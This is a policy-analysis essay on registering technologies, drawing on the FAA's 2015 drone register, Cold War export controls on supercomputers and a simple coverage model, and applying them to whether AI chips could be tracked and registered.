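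An American agency must normally publish a draft rule and consider comments before the rule takes effect. It can skip this step if it finds "good cause", for example because waiting would be contrary to the public interest. The FAA's *Registration and Marking Requirements for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2015) explains why the agency thought it could not wait. Reports of potentially unsafe drone flights had risen from 238 in 2014 to 1,133 in the first eleven months of 2015. In June, drones over a California wildfire had grounded firefighting aircraft for two and a half hours. Many buyers would know little about airspace rules, and the FAA wanted to reach them before they flew.

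The agency also feared that its paper register could not handle the number of drones. The law already required owners to register aircraft before flying them, but the FAA had never enforced this against hobbyists. The paper system took about 22 working days to issue a certificate. The FAA projected that using it for every small drone would cost the agency and owners more than $775 million over five years, compared with $56 million through 2020 for the online system.

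The FAA estimated that people flew 200,000 model aircraft in 2014, and its sales figures imply that the number of drones then grew faster than the number of reports. The average drone may therefore have been no more dangerous than before, despite the rise in reports, although pilots had good reason to worry about the total danger.

People outside government could give views on how registration should work, but they could not comment on the text of the rule before it took effect. In October the FAA asked for public comments and received more than 4,500 in about two weeks. It also gave a task force of manufacturers, retailers, aviation groups and police a month to make recommendations.

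The register came later than the FAA's urgency suggests. By the agency's estimates, Americans had acquired about a million drones before the holiday season began, and shops had presumably sold most of their Christmas stock by 21 December. The register was early mainly relative to the growth the FAA expected. The agency forecast sales of another 1.9 million recreational drones in 2016, and thought annual commercial sales could reach nearly 11 million by 2020. The commercial forecast was far too high. GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026) reports that in 2025 the FAA expected the whole commercial fleet to pass one million by the end of that year.

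### A short form and a thin record

The rule covered drones that weighed more than 250 grams and less than 55 pounds (25 kg). The task force chose the 250-gram threshold by estimating how hard a drone would hit the ground after falling from 500 feet, and how likely it was to strike an unprotected person in a crowded city. It calculated that drones of 250 grams or less would kill fewer than one person on the ground for every 20 million hours of flight. It left out collisions with aircraft because it had no data on them, even though near misses were a large part of the FAA's case for acting quickly.

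Hobbyists had to enter a name, a home address and an email address, and pay $5. The FAA waived the fee for the first 30 days, according to its *Unmanned Aircraft Registration System Takes Flight* (2015). Each hobbyist received a single number to put on every drone they owned. Those who already flew drones had until 19 February 2016 to register, while anyone with a new drone had to register before flying it outdoors. Commercial operators had to register each aircraft separately and give its maker, model and any serial number.

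Giving each owner a single number suited hobbyists who owned several aircraft, built their own or swapped parts between them. The FAA reasoned that a hobbyist would normally fly only one at a time. This made the form shorter, but it left the agency without a count of recreational drones or a record of which ones each person owned, much as the FCC had been with CB licences that covered several radios. If a thief scraped the number off a stolen drone, the FAA would have no serial number to trace its owner by.

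Even when an owner registered honestly, the registration number was of limited use because nobody could read it while the drone was flying. At first, owners could put the number inside the battery compartment. Before the rule came out, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, warned that officials would be able to identify only drones they recovered after a crash.

The FAA also decided against registration at sale. Some commenters thought nothing else would ensure that buyers registered. Retailers answered that their tills recorded the type of product but often not the serial number, and that many drones would be bought as gifts. They also doubted that anyone could build the necessary systems before Christmas. The FAA added that the law required registration to fly an aircraft, not to sell one. Because sellers did none of the recording, the register missed a major advantage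 of starting early.

The National Retail Federation suggested that manufacturers instead make drones that would not switch on until the owner had registered and entered an activation code. This would have placed the duty on a small number of manufacturers and worked for drones given as gifts. The FAA did not adopt the proposal.

### A quick start, then a court defeat

About 45,000 people registered in the first two days (Crowe 2016, *Nearly 300K Drone Owners Registered in First 30 Days*). The total reached 181,000 by 6 January and nearly 300,000 after a month (The Washington Times 2016). About 760,000 hobbyists had registered by May 2017, when a court ruled on the register, according to *That Won't Fly*, a summary of the case by the law firm Kelley Drye.

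John Taylor, a lawyer who flew model aircraft near Washington, DC, had filed his challenge on 24 December 2015, three days after the register opened. He represented himself, according to Katten's *Model Aircraft Registration Rule Shot Down by DC Circuit*. He relied on a 2012 law in which Congress had barred the FAA from making any rules about model aircraft. The law defined a model aircraft as one flown within sight for recreation, which covered most hobbyists' drones.

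The FAA argued that it had made no new demand on hobbyists, because the law already required all aircraft to be registered and the agency had only begun enforcing this for model aircraft. Judge Brett Kavanaugh, writing for a federal appeals court in *John Taylor v. Michael Huerta* (2017), rejected this argument. The rule required people who had never had to deal with the FAA to pay a fee, supply information and mark their aircraft, and they faced up to three years in prison if they did not register. "Statutory interpretation does not get much simpler," he wrote. The court accepted that registration might well improve safety, but said that only Congress could lift its ban on new FAA rules for model aircraft.

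The ruling struck down the rule for hobbyists and left it in place for commercial operators. About seven months later, Congress required hobbyists to register again, in a defence bill that became law in December 2017. The bill put the old rule back into effect, so the FAA did not have to write a new one. Rupprecht Law, the website of one of the lawyers who had challenged the agency, quotes the provision.

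### How many owners complied?

In 2018 Congress ordered a study of compliance from the National Academy of Public Administration, an independent body that advises government. The academy finished it in May 2020, and the FAA's *Assessment of Aircraft Registration for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) includes both the study and the agency's reply. The researchers interviewed more than 40 people, read official documents and compared the drone register with other federal registers. They did not survey owners or inspect drones.

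To estimate the compliance rate, the academy therefore relied on the FAA's forecasters, who thought Americans owned 40% more recreational drones than there were recreational registrations. There were about 1.1 million registrations in February 2020, which implied 440,000 additional drones. The FAA attributed half of these to registered owners who had more than one drone, and between a quarter and a half, or 110,000 to 220,000 drones, to owners who had failed to register.

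On these figures, between 86% and 93% of recreational drones belonged to registered owners. The academy called the shortfall substantial, but this would be an impressive result for a register that began when about a million drones were already privately owned.

The figures are too weak to show that registration worked. They draw on market research and a survey by a model aircraft association, whose members are probably more likely than other owners to know the rules. The data did not separate drones too light to need registration from the rest, and manufacturers would not reveal how many they had sold. Because a single registration number covered all of an owner's drones, the FAA had to guess how many drones even registered owners had.

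The FAA's earlier sales figures suggest a much larger gap. Its estimate for 2014 and its forecasts for 2015 and 2016 add up to 3.7 million recreational drones. The 760,000 hobbyists on the register in 2017 would have had to own almost five each to account for them all, whereas the academy's figures imply about 1.2 each. The forecasts may have been too high, and many of the drones may have weighed under 250 grams or soon broken. One commenter on the FAA's plans predicted that many would not survive their first flight. Even so, coverage could have been well below 86%.

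The academy also doubted the FAA's assumption that every commercial operator had registered. It compared the about 400,000 aircraft that operators had registered by 2020 with the FAA's figure of more than 600,000 sales in 2016 alone. That sales figure was a forecast from the 2015 rule, so it is poor evidence that operators evaded registration.

Some owners probably failed to register because nobody had told them to. The academy found that many online listings did not mention registration and that very few manufacturers put a notice on or in the box. It recommended clearer labels and suggested that the FAA consider requiring software locks similar to the activation codes retailers had proposed in 2015. The FAA agreed about the labels but not the locks, which it said would need new regulations.

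Later registration totals do not clearly show whether the policy worked. The FAA reported more than two million registrations by January 2021, but Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026) gives an official figure of just over one million registered drones in December 2024. Registrations last three years, so the earlier figure may include lapsed registrations that the later one leaves out.

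### Making drones identify themselves

The academy concluded that the register, as the FAA designed it, could not reliably connect a drone to its owner. The FAA's remedy was Remote ID, a rule that took effect in April 2021 and requires most drones to broadcast their identity and location by radio as they fly. Anyone nearby with a suitable receiver can use the signal to identify a drone in the air, without having to be close enough to read a number, as they would with a car's plate. The FCC had considered something similar for CB radios in the 1970s.

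The signal contains no name or address, so a police officer who picks it up still needs access to the register. GAO's *Drones* (2024) found that this access was still missing more than three years after the rule took effect. The state, local and tribal police agencies that GAO contacted knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in an investigation. The FAA was building a connection that would give police registration details in real time, and the Department of Homeland Security was building an app to use it, but neither had a plan or a timetable for release.

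By January 2026 the FAA had built the connection, and in March it showed police at a national conference how to look up drones flying nearby. The Department of Homeland Security had expected to finish planning its app by August 2025, but GAO still lists that recommendation as open.

Remote ID signals also have a short range because drones send them over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Commercial operators told GAO that managing traffic would require live data over a network. The FAA says a forthcoming rule on flights beyond the operator's sight will show how to provide that data. The rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

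### What the haste bought

By moving quickly, the FAA obtained contact details for nearly 300,000 owners within a month. Many of them had probably just acquired their first drone. The FAA has since used the register to warn owners about wildfires and major sporting events. Warnings are useful even if some owners never receive them, so the register did not need high coverage for this purpose.

Opening the register just before the sales boom probably had little effect on long-term coverage. If recreational drones break or go out of use within a few years, most of those flying in 2020 were bought well after the register opened, and a register that began in mid-2016 could have included them just as easily. But it would have missed the first few months of flying by people who received drones for Christmas 2015, when they were least likely to know the rules.

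The rush also affected what the register contained. The FAA chose a form that people could complete before Christmas, then spent the next decade trying to make the records useful to police. With more time, it could have worked with retailers and manufacturers on recording serial numbers, though it would still have needed new legal powers to make sellers register buyers.

The FAA lost in court because of the 2012 ban, not because it skipped the comment period. Kavanaugh did not discuss that in his opinion, and the ban would have defeated the same rule even after years of consultation. People had raised the ban with the FAA before the rule came out, but the agency went ahead anyway.

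If the FAA had gone to Congress first, it would have avoided the lawsuit, but getting the authority might have taken years. Congress had banned such rules only three years earlier. By the time it reversed itself, hundreds of thousands of people had registered without much trouble, which may have made the vote easier. If so, acting before it had the authority helped the FAA, though it also led to about seven months in which hobbyists had no duty to register.

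## Could powerful computers be tracked once they became ordinary products?

Powerful computers became ordinary products while the United States was trying to keep track of them, whereas drones were already a consumer product when the FAA began to register them. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the other main producer, agreed to coordinate exports of the ten or so fastest models, which they listed by name. They added new machines that passed 100 million calculations a second. By 2004 a typical new desktop was roughly 60 to 120 times as fast as that threshold, based on figures in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006).

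The American controls licensed exports rather than registering owners, and they did not cover computers that stayed in the country. But to enforce them, officials had to know where exported machines were and who was using them, which is much the same problem as keeping a register up to date.

### Licences, safeguards and the vendor's engineers

Until the mid-1980s, nearly every computer sale to a communist country needed the Commerce Department's approval. The government wanted to stop its rivals from using American machines to design nuclear weapons, break codes or hunt submarines. Personal computers made such broad controls impractical, because manufacturers around the world were selling millions of them through many dealers. The department began lifting controls on personal computers in January 1985 and concentrated on the most powerful machines.

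Supercomputers sold to less trusted countries came with conditions, such as 24-hour surveillance, software that logged the machine's activity, or limits on who could use it. India's weather bureau installed an American Cray in 1986 under terms that kept other Indian scientists from using it. Partly in response, Indian engineers built parallel computers from Western chips that anyone could buy. By 1995 they had installed more than 30 machines from one family, including some in Russia.

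Vendors did much of the tracking of supercomputers. They shipped the machines directly to users, and their engineers installed and serviced them, so the vendor would probably notice if a machine was moved or expanded. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, calls these engineers the vendors' "eyes and ears". The study found few cases of a hostile country secretly obtaining and using a Western supercomputer during the Cold War.

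In 1991 the United States and Japan replaced the list of names with a threshold of 195 MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Engineers calculated a machine's MTOPS from its hardware, without running a test program. The formula combined the speed of each processing element with the length of the numbers it handled and, to a lesser extent, the speed at which data moved inside the machine. This gave officials one scale for very different designs, but real performance could differ from the calculated figure by a factor of two.

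From 1996 the licensing threshold for computer exports depended on the destination. Exports to Western Europe and Japan needed no licence. Exports to a second group, including South America, South Africa and much of South-East Asia, needed one above 10,000 MTOPS. For a third group of 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, the threshold was 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. Iran, Iraq and five other countries faced a virtual embargo.

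### What makes a machine controllable?

Goodman and colleagues wanted to find the level below which control was no longer practical. They defined controllability as how well officials and vendors could track a computer's location, monitor its operation and enforce its proper use at a tolerable cost. They treated it as a matter of degree and named six features that affect it.

| Feature | Easier to track | Harder to track |
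|---|---|---|
| Size | Needs special power and liquid cooling | Fits in a rack or on a desk |
| Age | Still with its first buyer | Several years old and resold |
| Scalability | The vendor's engineers must expand it | The owner can plug in more processors |
| Number installed | A dozen | Tens of thousands |
| Sales channel | The maker ships to the user | Dealers and resellers handle it |
| Price of the basic model | Above $1 million | Below about $500,000 |

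Companies' estimates of how many machines they could track ranged from about 200 to several thousand. The $500,000 mark mattered because many universities and corporate departments could spend that much on their own authority, which greatly enlarged the market. Several of the features reflect how much an owner depends on the vendor, who has no reason to visit if the owner can move, expand and repair the machine alone. The Commerce Department's announcement of a follow-up study, reproduced in Young's *HPC Report* (1998), lists vendor support as a separate factor and mentions that buyers could by then get new and used systems by mail order.

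To derive a lower limit for the threshold, the 1995 study first looked for the most powerful machine that was already uncontrollable. It chose two, the Cray CS6400 and the Silicon Graphics Challenge. A basic version cost a few hundred thousand dollars or less, and the owner could later add processors, up to 64 in the Cray and 36 in the Challenge. The study therefore rated each machine at its full capacity, whatever the buyer had first ordered. Both makers were confident they knew where nearly all their machines were, but they could not know how powerful each had become. A register can likewise have the right owner and address for a machine but miss that it is now ten times as powerful.

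The study then compared these machines with the best computers that Russia, China and India could build themselves. Whichever was faster set the lower limit, because there is no point in denying a country something it already has. The Western machines were faster, which put the limit at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. The study assumed that a new model would become uncontrollable about two years after its launch, once many had been sold and a second-hand market had formed. It therefore projected that the limit would reach about 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before 2000.

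The upper limit came from the military uses the controls were meant to prevent. One group of uses needed at least 7,000 MTOPS and another at least 10,000. In 1995 the government could still choose a threshold that was enforceable and low enough to cover the first group, but by the study's forecast it would lose that option within about two years.

President Clinton relaxed the controls that October, largely because of this study. GAO objected in *Export Controls* (1998) that the study lacked evidence for its claim that the machines were uncontrollable. The objection has some force, since the estimates of how many machines a company could track came from companies that wanted looser rules. The follow-up study by Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) concluded that hardware controls were still viable but much weaker than before. It had become hard to find a military use that was extremely important,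 likely to interest a hostile country, and impossible without a computer that officials could control.

### The threshold chases the market

The government kept raising the threshold. These levels are for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia, except the 1991 and 1994 figures, which applied more generally.

| Year | Threshold (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
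| 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

The threshold rose nearly a thousandfold in about eleven years, doubling roughly every 13 months, but it often lagged behind ordinary products. When Clinton visited Silicon Graphics in early 1993, an employee asked him to raise the limit because the company's workstations now counted as supercomputers. By late 2000, manufacturers expected to sell a single processor rated at 6,100 MTOPS, three times the level at which a Chinese military buyer had needed a licence four years earlier.

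Supercomputers became ordinary partly because their makers began to use the same processors as personal computers and workstations. Developing a fast processor cost billions of dollars, which only the huge market for those smaller machines could repay. As a result, each improvement in office computers also increased the computing power available to weapons designers.

Officials also raised the threshold based on forecasts, not all of which came true. They justified the 2002 level by predicting that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would become common. When GAO checked, only one of the ten companies it surveyed had such a server, according to IT World Canada. In this case, officials had loosened the control before the servers were widely available. GAO concluded that the government had relied too heavily on evidence from the computer industry.

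### Inspecting machines after delivery

The 1996 rules let exporters decide for themselves whether a customer in the third group was civilian. In 1997 it emerged that several computers had gone without a licence to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a Chinese military institute. The institute had bought its computer from a Hong Kong distributor for Sun Microsystems, and the machine went back to the United States that November.

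Congress responded with a law that took effect on 18 November 1997. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a country in the third group, and other agencies had ten days to object. The department also had to verify every such machine after delivery, whether or not it had needed a licence.

The advance notices helped agencies catch some doubtful sales. GAO reported in *Export Controls* (1999) that agencies reviewed 938 proposed exports between February 1998 and March 1999 and demanded a licence application for 101. The department approved 16, refused six and returned the other 79 without a decision, which in practice blocked those sales. Nine of the 101 involved customers who had already received a powerful computer without a licence.

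Verifying delivered machines was harder. Commerce sent pairs of agents abroad for two or three weeks at a time, or asked embassy staff to visit. They noted each machine's serial number and location, looked for upgrades, asked who could use it remotely, and considered whether the security around it seemed excessive for a business. In the first year, they completed checks on 104 of 390 machines, or 27%.

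| Destination | Machines exported | Checks completed |
|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 |
| Israel | 82 | 42 |
| Russia | 33 | 21 |
| India | 29 | 20 |
| Other countries | 55 | 20 |

Vendors thought they could keep track of as many as 390 machines, so the number was not the main obstacle. China did not allow any checks until June 1998, and the agreement it then signed did not cover machines sold earlier or without a Chinese certificate naming the user. These two exclusions account for 187 of the 190 missing checks in China. Outside China, inspectors reached about half the machines within the year.

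All 104 completed checks were favourable, but an unfinished one found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user. Even favourable checks had limited value, because an inspector can confirm that a computer is where it should be without learning what it calculates. GAO concluded in 2004 that such visits gave only limited assurance about how buyers used sensitive goods.

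The department complained that the visits took agents away from investigations and would soon become impossible as computers grew cheaper and faster. GAO asked for examples of other checks that agents had missed as a result, but the department had none, so it is unclear how much other work the visits displaced. Part of the problem was that the law tied inspections to a fixed 2,000 MTOPS even as the licensing threshold rose. Congress relaxed that requirement in October 1999, but a backlog of about 700 inspections remained in January 2002, some for machines no longer advanced enough to control.

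### Clusters of cheap machines

A buyer could also avoid the threshold by connecting many small computers, each below the limit, and using free software to divide the work among them. Goodman and colleagues had recognised in 1995 that such clusters could not be controlled, because nobody could restrict the ordinary workstations and network cables they were made from. About 16 workstations could already match a more integrated machine on many tasks.

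They nevertheless decided not to let clusters set the lower limit. Ordinary networks were 10 to 100 times worse at moving data than the connections inside a supercomputer. This hardly mattered for image analysis, where each computer could work on its own portion, but it seriously limited clusters in weather prediction, where processors must keep exchanging results. A cluster with a high theoretical rating could therefore still be a poor substitute for a supercomputer.

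By 2000, clusters of readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new threshold of 28,000. On paper, 18 to 23 of that summer's fastest mass-market processors had the same combined rating. In *Export Controls* (2000), GAO judged the whole system ineffective. Experts at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory told GAO that people in China and India knew how to build clusters, though running them well was harder than building them.

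The auditors collected twelve ideas for reform, most of which did not address clusters. One was to fit each exported computer with a device that would report on it from abroad. Officials replied that this needed the buyer's cooperation, that an unsupervised owner could tamper with the device, and that the device could not show how the computer was being used. Another idea was to restrict the fast networking equipment that clusters need, but the industry thought only some of the most advanced equipment could be controlled.

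In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls, adopted a new measure called adjusted peak performance. It is the rate at which a computer can add and multiply numbers at least 64 bits long, in weighted trillions of operations per second. The measure suits scientific simulation better than MTOPS did, but it still rates hardware by its theoretical speed and doesn't show how many small machines an owner has joined together. It would also underrate AI chips, which mostly calculate with much shorter numbers.

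### Do AI chips pass the same tests?

The 1995 criteria give different results for a single AI chip and for a cluster large enough to train a leading model.

| Feature | One AI chip | A cluster of 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Fails: small enough to carry | Holds: needs a large building and power supply |
| Age | Fails: easy to resell | Partly holds: the site stays, but chips come and go |
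| Scalability | Fails: made to work in groups | Fails: the owner can add more |
| Number installed | Fails: millions | Holds: few sites |
| Sales channel | Fails: often passes through resellers | Partly holds: a buyer this large is hard to miss |
| Price | Fails: tens of thousands of dollars | Holds: hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Vendor dependence | Mostly fails: owners can run it alone | Partly holds: large sites need more support |

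A single AI chip fails nearly every test, and more clearly than the workstations that officials failed to track in the 1990s. A large cluster looks more like an old supercomputer, but someone could assemble one from chips bought in small lots, just as buyers of workstations did. Slow networks still offer some protection, because chips scattered across many sites are much less useful for training a large model together than for running finished models separately. An evader who wants to train a large model therefore has reason to bring the chips into one place, where they are easier to find.

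AI chips are easier to control than the computers of the 1990s mainly at the manufacturing stage, because few factories can make advanced ones. A government could record the chips as they leave those factories. Officials in the 1990s tried to track finished computers, which were assembled from parts that were already widely available and, in 1995, sold by dozens of independent companies. The advantage will shrink if more countries learn to make competitive chips, or if chips sold for gaming and office work become good enough for the same tasks.

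Any threshold for AI clusters would also become outdated. Suppose that chips double in speed every two years and a government registers clusters with at least the computing power of 1,000 current chips. Four years later, an owner would reach the threshold with only 250 new chips, and officials would have many more owners to register. If the threshold were instead a count of 1,000 chips, fewer owners would reach it, but someone with 999 new chips could have four times as much unregistered computing power as the rule originally allowed.

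## What does delay cost a register, and what does it buy?

Five American states waited until 1913 to register cars and still ended up with working registers. Canada waited until the 1990s to register rifles and shotguns, and its register may have missed more than a third of the country's guns. A simple model can show how much of this difference comes from how quickly owners buy new units and discard old ones. The model is our own illustration, not a published result, and it leaves out a great deal.

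### How coverage grows after a register opens

Suppose N units are in use. The stock grows at a rate g a year, and owners scrap, lose or break units at a rate d a year. Buyers therefore take (g + d)N new units a year, dN to replace old ones and gN to add to the stock. On the day the register opens, owners register a share c of the units already in use. From then on, sellers record a share s of new units, and nobody registers an old one.

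The number of registered units, R, rises as sellers record new ones and falls as registered ones retire:

dR/dt = s(g + d)N − d × R

Coverage, C, is R divided by N. Since N is itself growing at the rate g, coverage changes as follows:

dC/dt = (g + d)(s − C)

The solution is:

C(t) = s − (s − c)e^(−(g + d)t)

Coverage starts at c and climbs towards s but never passes it. The gap that legacy units leave halves every 0.69/(g + d) years, because old units wear out and new ones increasingly outnumber those that remain.

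For guns, we assume that the stock grows by 2% a year and that 1% of it is retired each year. The retirement rate comes from the researcher Philip Cook, who chose it as a conservative "what if" figure, according to The Trace (2023), an American news site that covers guns. Cook thought the true rate was above zero but unlikely to be as high as 5%. A rate of 1% implies an average life of a century. Bruce Seiler, who co-founded a charity that destroys unwanted guns, said in The Trace (2021) that many American guns could stay in circulation for at least that long.

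The Federal Highway Administration's car counts rise from 32,920 in 1903 to 458,377 in 1910, which is growth of 46% a year, or a continuous rate of 0.38. We assume that 10% of cars went out of use each year, in line with Grubler's estimate of their working lives.

For AI chips, Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, which is a continuous growth rate of 0.83 a year. The retirement rate of 20% a year, which implies an average life of five years, is again an assumption.

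| | Guns | American cars, 1903–1910 | Nvidia chips, by computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate (g) | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| Retirement rate (d) | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Time for the legacy gap to halve | 23 years | 1.4 years | 8 months |
| Growth of the stock with each year of delay | 2% | 46% | 130% |

The result for guns is sensitive to the retirement rate. If 5% of guns disappeared each year, the gap would halve in about ten years. American sales suggest a somewhat faster pace than the table's. TheGunMag, a gun-rights magazine, reports that about 13.6 million guns entered the American market in one recent year. That is 3.9% of the 352 million guns that The Trace calculates from Cook's rate. At that pace, the gap would halve in 18 years.

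The lifespan of AI chips is disputed, but it matters much less here. Goedecke, a software engineer, cites the head of Amazon's cloud business, who claimed in February 2026 that the business had never retired a server with Nvidia's A100, which went on sale in 2020. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* argues that three-year-old chips become economically obsolete once competitors have much better ones, even if the old chips still work. An obsolete chip may go to a smaller buyer, and a register would still have to follow it. Any retirement rate from zero to a third a year puts the halving time between seven and ten months, because the halving time depends mostly on growth.

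Whether officials count chips or computing power matters more. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the number of chips in leading AI clusters and the performance of each chip have both grown 1.6-fold a year. If the number of chips worldwide grows at the same pace, a register that counts chips would take about a year to halve its gap. Growth can also be faster than 2.3-fold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, a rate that would halve the gap in about six months.

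### The share recovers, but the number grows

The formula for coverage does not include the starting date. If the rates stay constant, a register that opens two years late will have the same coverage two years after opening as an early register had at that age. This is surprising, because the usual argument for registering early is that later will be too late. Delay harms coverage least when a technology is growing fast, because new units soon far outnumber the ones that officials missed.

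The absolute number of unregistered units behaves differently. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to the power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Suppose the stock starts at one million H100-equivalents and grows 2.3-fold a year, with 20% retiring each year. Suppose also that owners register half of the existing stock on the day the register opens, and sellers record 95% of new units.

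| | Register opens now | Register opens in two years |
|---|---|---|
| Unregistered on opening day | 0.5 million | 2.6 million |
| Coverage two years after opening | 89% | 89% |
| Unregistered two years after opening | 0.57 million | 3.0 million |
| Unregistered four years from now | 1.6 million | 3.0 million |

At the same age, a chip register started two years late misses about 5.3 times as many units as one started early, because the stock of chips grows that much in two years. For guns, a two-year delay would increase the number missed by only 4%. Each year of delay therefore adds little to the number of guns missed, but an incomplete gun register takes decades to recover. Officials can soon bring a chip register back to covering a high percentage of the stock, but the number of chips missed rises steeply with every year of delay.

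By year four, the early register is missing more units than on the day it opened. About 1.4 million of the 1.6 million missing units are new ones that sellers failed to record. Once a fast-growing register is a few years old, even a small share of unrecorded sales accounts for more missing units than officials missed at the start.

Whether the share or the number matters more depends on the register's purpose. For police who find an abandoned car, the share matters because it determines how likely the car is to be on the register. Thorp's 90% test also depends on the share, since it concerns how far an officer can trust a search that finds no record. A tax authority cares mainly about the share too, because losing 2% of revenue is tolerable whatever the size of the country.

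The number of unregistered units matters when somebody could do serious harm with a fixed quantity of them. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* puts total shipments from the five biggest designers at about 20 million chips as of late 2025. A register that covered 99% of them would miss about 200,000, as many as the AI company xAI has in its Colossus cluster. The missing chips would probably include many weak ones and belong to many different people, so they would not amount to a second Colossus unless someone collected them, which 99% coverage alone could not rule out.

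A world average can also hide a large local gap. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, within a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. A register that missed only these chips would omit about 3% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that companies had sold worldwide by then, but about a third of China's total.

If the danger comes only from someone matching the leading developers, the share of chips missing from the register is a better guide than the number missing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that the performance of leading clusters doubles every nine months, slightly faster than Nvidia's total computing power has grown. An evader who wanted to keep up would have to gather more unregistered computing power every year, so a constant share of missing chips would not become more dangerous over time. If the danger instead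 begins at a fixed level of computing power, the growing number of missing chips is the better guide.

### When the rates change

Few technologies grow at a constant rate for long. As a market fills, closing the gap depends less on new buyers and more on old units wearing out. Federal Highway Administration counts of cars imply that, with a retirement rate of 10%, a gap that halved in 1.4 years before 1910 would have taken about 3.4 years to halve in the 1920s and 5.9 years in the 1930s. If stocks stopped growing, the gap would take three and a half years to halve for AI chips, up from eight months, and 69 years for guns.

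A government that waits until a boom is over therefore starts with a larger legacy stock and recovers more slowly. Nobody knows when the AI boom will end, but its growth has already slowed. The computing capacity added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI.

The shares c and s can also change during the delay. A handful of sellers with engineers on site can keep good records, as supercomputer makers did, but the thousands of grocers who sold arsenic mostly did not. Delay also gives opponents time to organise. Canada's long-gun register faced lawsuits and provinces that refused to help run it, which made it harder to enrol existing owners. Suppose that in the chip example two years of delay lowered c from 50% to 30% and s from 95% to 85%. Two years after opening, the register would cover 78% of units instead of 89%,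 and miss 6.1 million instead of 3.0 million. The effect of the lower c would soon fade, but the lower s would keep reducing coverage until officials persuaded or forced sellers to keep better records.

Delay lowers these shares, c and s, when it brings more sellers, more resale and stronger opposition, but it can raise them when it gives the state something useful to offer or a better way to keep records. In 1927 American broadcasters had a strong reason to apply for new licences because the airwaves had become crowded. Forty years of licensing made it easier for New Zealand to enrol gun owners in 2023. British car dealers now register vehicles electronically, which was impossible in 1904.

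The model also assumes that a correct entry stays correct. If a share m of entries goes wrong each year and nobody repairs them, coverage settles at:

s(g + d)/(g + d + m)

If 5% of entries went wrong each year and sellers recorded every new unit, the car register would settle at about 91% accuracy and the chip register at about 95%, because most of their entries would be recent. The gun register would settle at 38%, however early it opened. This helps explain why New Zealand's first register decayed despite its early start. For a long-lived object, the budget for checking entries probably matters more than the opening date.

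### The case for waiting

So far the model assumes that the government is right to want a register. While a technology is young, officials may have no good way of knowing whether it is, which is the first half of Collingridge's dilemma. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his conclusion in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that by the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

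Collingridge's example was the car. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains that governments could easily have changed how people designed and used cars in 1908, but nobody could have foreseen lead pollution or the social effects of mass ownership. By the time these were obvious, too many other things depended on the car. Collingridge recommended making decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo easily. He thought it was hopeless to try to escape the dilemma through better forecasting, as other writers had hoped to do.

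The dilemma supports waiting just as well as acting early, which is what people often cite it for. If nobody can yet say what harm a register would help to prevent, officials can't easily justify asking owners for their names, and they don't know what information to ask for. Most new technologies probably never need a register. Suppose one in ten eventually does, and opening a register costs a fixed amount for each existing unit. Registering all ten early would then cost as much as waiting and registering the one that needs it after its stock has grown tenfold. At the rates used above, tenfold growth takes about six years for cars, five years for AI chips if their number grows 1.6-fold a year, and 115 years for guns. This comparison slightly favours early registration because it ignores the yearly cost of running nine unnecessary registers. It also ignores any harm that a register could have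 prevented in the meantime, which might be much larger than either cost.

An early definition can easily be wrong. A government that set a speed threshold for AI chips would have to decide which calculations to count. According to Epoch AI, developers have moved over the past decade or so from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit or even 4-bit ones, and halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed. By that rule, the same chip could be rated eight times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 32-bit ones. Simply counting chips would ignore differences in computing power. Epoch AI's sales data for 2024 include about 960,000 H20s, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with the combined computing power of only 144,000 H100s.

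Computing power is becoming a less reliable measure of what chips can do. Epoch AI's *AI chips* summarises a November 2026 analysis which, after also accounting for memory and communication between chips, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. A register designed in 2024 might not have recorded memory. The American government has also changed its export rules for AI chips repeatedly. It tightened them in 2023, extended them to the H20 in April 2025 and partly loosened them later that year. If a register had used the same definitions, each change could have forced owners to file again.

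Running a register can be wasteful even when its definition is right. The FCC processed millions of CB radio applications for a list it hardly used. Maintaining such a list takes staff away from other work, and officials who have built a register may be reluctant to close it. Waiting can also make registration cheaper. The FAA expected a paper register of drones to cost about fourteen times as much as an online one, so a government that had registered hobbyists' aircraft in the 1980s would have paid for a system it later had to replace.

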